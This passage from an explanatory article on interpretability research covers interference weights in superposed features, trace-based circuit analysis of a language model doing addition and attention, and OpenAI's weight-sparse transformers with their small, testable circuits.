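This weight is the same for every text, so in principle we could follow the largest weights back from the output as in any other network. Interference makes this difficult. Millions of features share a much shorter list of numbers, so their directions overlap, and two unrelated features can have a large weight between them. In the arrangement of five concepts in a plane, each concept has a weight of −0.81 to two unrelated concepts. Ameisen and colleagues examined a feature that makes the names of games more likely and found that many of its largest weights connected it to unrelated concepts.

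Their remedy is to multiply each weight by a factor based on activation data:

score = V_st × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t],

where a_s and a_t are the features' activations and E is the average over many texts. A weight of 3 between two features that are never active together scores zero. A weight of 0.5 scores 0.4 if the factor is 0.8. For the game feature, this put many more related concepts at the top.

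The correction has two weaknesses. It gives some extremely small weights high scores because their features are often active together. It also misses inhibition, because if one feature always prevents another from becoming active, the two are never active together and the score is zero even though the weight matters.

Interference also shrinks when the analysis covers only a narrow task. For two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues kept the features that were active on at least 10 of 10,000 problems. This left 2,931 features in an 18-layer model, and most connections made sense. Some features responded to a particular pair of final digits. Those for 6 and 9, for example, fed features for sums ending in 5.

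The model needs these intermediate features because no feature computed directly from the digits can respond to all pairs that add up to 5 and only those pairs. A learned feature adds up its inputs before it applies a threshold, so its total for 1 + 4 plus its total for 2 + 3 equals its total for 1 + 3 plus its total for 2 + 4. If the first two totals exceed the threshold, at least one of the other two must as well, and the feature then also responds to a pair that doesn't add up to 5.

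Because of the same addition, each connection links only one source to one target, though several connections can be joined into a path. Two sources may interact at the target's threshold, just as inputs may interact at a shared hidden unit, but the method does not test the two sources together. People found the digit pairs by looking at when each feature was active.

Ameisen and colleagues mostly trace one text at a time, which avoids much of the interference. These traces hold attention fixed, so they show what the model copied from an earlier token but not why. For example, when a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The trace connects this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but omits the step of matching the two occurrences of "Aunt".

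An attention score is a sum of products, each multiplying one feature of the query token by one feature of the key token. The score then multiplies the information copied from the key token, so attention can create interactions between three or more features. A July 2025 method listed in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* explains attention through these pairs of query and key features and adds them to the traces.

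The transcoder also only approximates the MLP layers. When transcoder features replaced these layers in the 18-layer model, it predicted the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest predictions. When Ameisen and colleagues switched off features in the original model, the effects on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence predicted from the traces.

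### How much of a model's weights is interference

Olah and colleagues suggest defining interference either as the difference between a weight and its ideal value in a model with room for every concept, or as any weight whose removal does not make predictions worse. They compared two training runs of a small network with 100 concepts in 20 dimensions. The real weights were clearly positive in both runs, while the interference weights in one run were independent of those in the other. In a more realistic version, real and interference weights overlapped in size, so size alone was a poor way to tell them apart.

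*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) measured interference in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, trained on real text. Writing out every weight between the model's tokens, positions, learned features and outputs gave about 331 million weights.

Large weights can be misleading. For example, the largest direct weight from the token "IN" favours "utions" as the next token, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight changes the prediction, the prediction gets worse. In other cases, large weights are a good guide. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights favour parts of Chinese characters and improve the predictions.

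Turner and colleagues estimated how much each weight changes the model's output probabilities. Removing the 70 percent of weights with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01, while removing the smallest weights did much more damage. They also tested a random sample of weights by removing each one and checking whether the predictions got better or worse. On average, 47.6 percent of the sampled weights helped. That figure includes some noise, because a weight with no real effect would appear helpful about half the time. But tens of percent of the sampled weights still helped when they counted only the statistically clear cases.

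That still leaves tens of millions of weights to interpret in a one-layer model. Turner and colleagues conclude that filtering in this set of features will not make the model simple enough to read, and that finding a better set of features is the most promising approach. For now, tracing through feature weights requires activation data at every step, and even with that data it finds paths rather than high-order interactions.

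### Transformers with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI try to prevent superposition during training. After every training step, they keep only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training continues. Unlike an L1 penalty, this rule fixes the number of nonzero weights in advance. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

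Setting some weights to zero makes the proposition about shared hidden units useful again. If we keep only the larger half of the weights into each hidden layer of the example network, only five of the eleven candidate sets can reach a common hidden unit: {1,2}, {2,3}, {2,4}, {3,4} and {2,3,4}. Deleting weights after training changes the network's predictions, but if the limit applies during training, the remaining weights can adjust.

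Gao and colleagues trained their models on Python code and studied 20 simple tasks, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could do it, which they call a circuit:

1. Every node gets a switch. A node is a hidden unit, one channel of an attention layer, or a place where a layer reads or writes one number in a token's list.
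2. A node that is switched off keeps its average value over the training text, so it carries no information about the current case.
3. A training procedure adjusts the switches to keep both the task error and the number of active nodes low.
4. The nonzero weights between the remaining nodes are the circuit's connections.

At the same task error, the circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model with a similar overall loss. Gao and colleagues also ran the opposite test, switching off only the circuit's nodes. Performance on the task dropped severely, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

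The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One hidden unit is active on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a later attention layer, the first unit determines where the last token attends and the second determines what it copies. Attention multiplies these two pieces of information, so the units interact.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause errors. The full model failed on long nested lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is stronger evidence than a small circuit with a low error.

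The search finds groups of any size automatically, but the effects of a group's members may simply add up without interacting. Gao and colleagues worked out by hand how the nodes combine, which took about a day for each of three circuits. A finite-difference test on the nodes could do part of this work.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best models. Reducing the number of nonzero weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed gave smaller circuits and better predictions.

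To study ordinary models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar change in a second task had a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary.

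Work in 2026 has supported part of the approach. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights individually, far more than in dense models. This result is about single connections and does not show how several combine. Turner and colleagues also cite a replication by Drori in which small, readable circuits did not always reflect the model's actual computation. The search selects for a small circuit that gives the right answers, whether or not the full model reaches them the same way.

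Removing weights after training does not seem to have the same benefit. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) pruned image transformers and looked for circuits in what was left. The circuits contained 7.3 percent of the attention heads and MLP units in the original model, and between 0.45 and 1.52 percentage points more in the pruned models.
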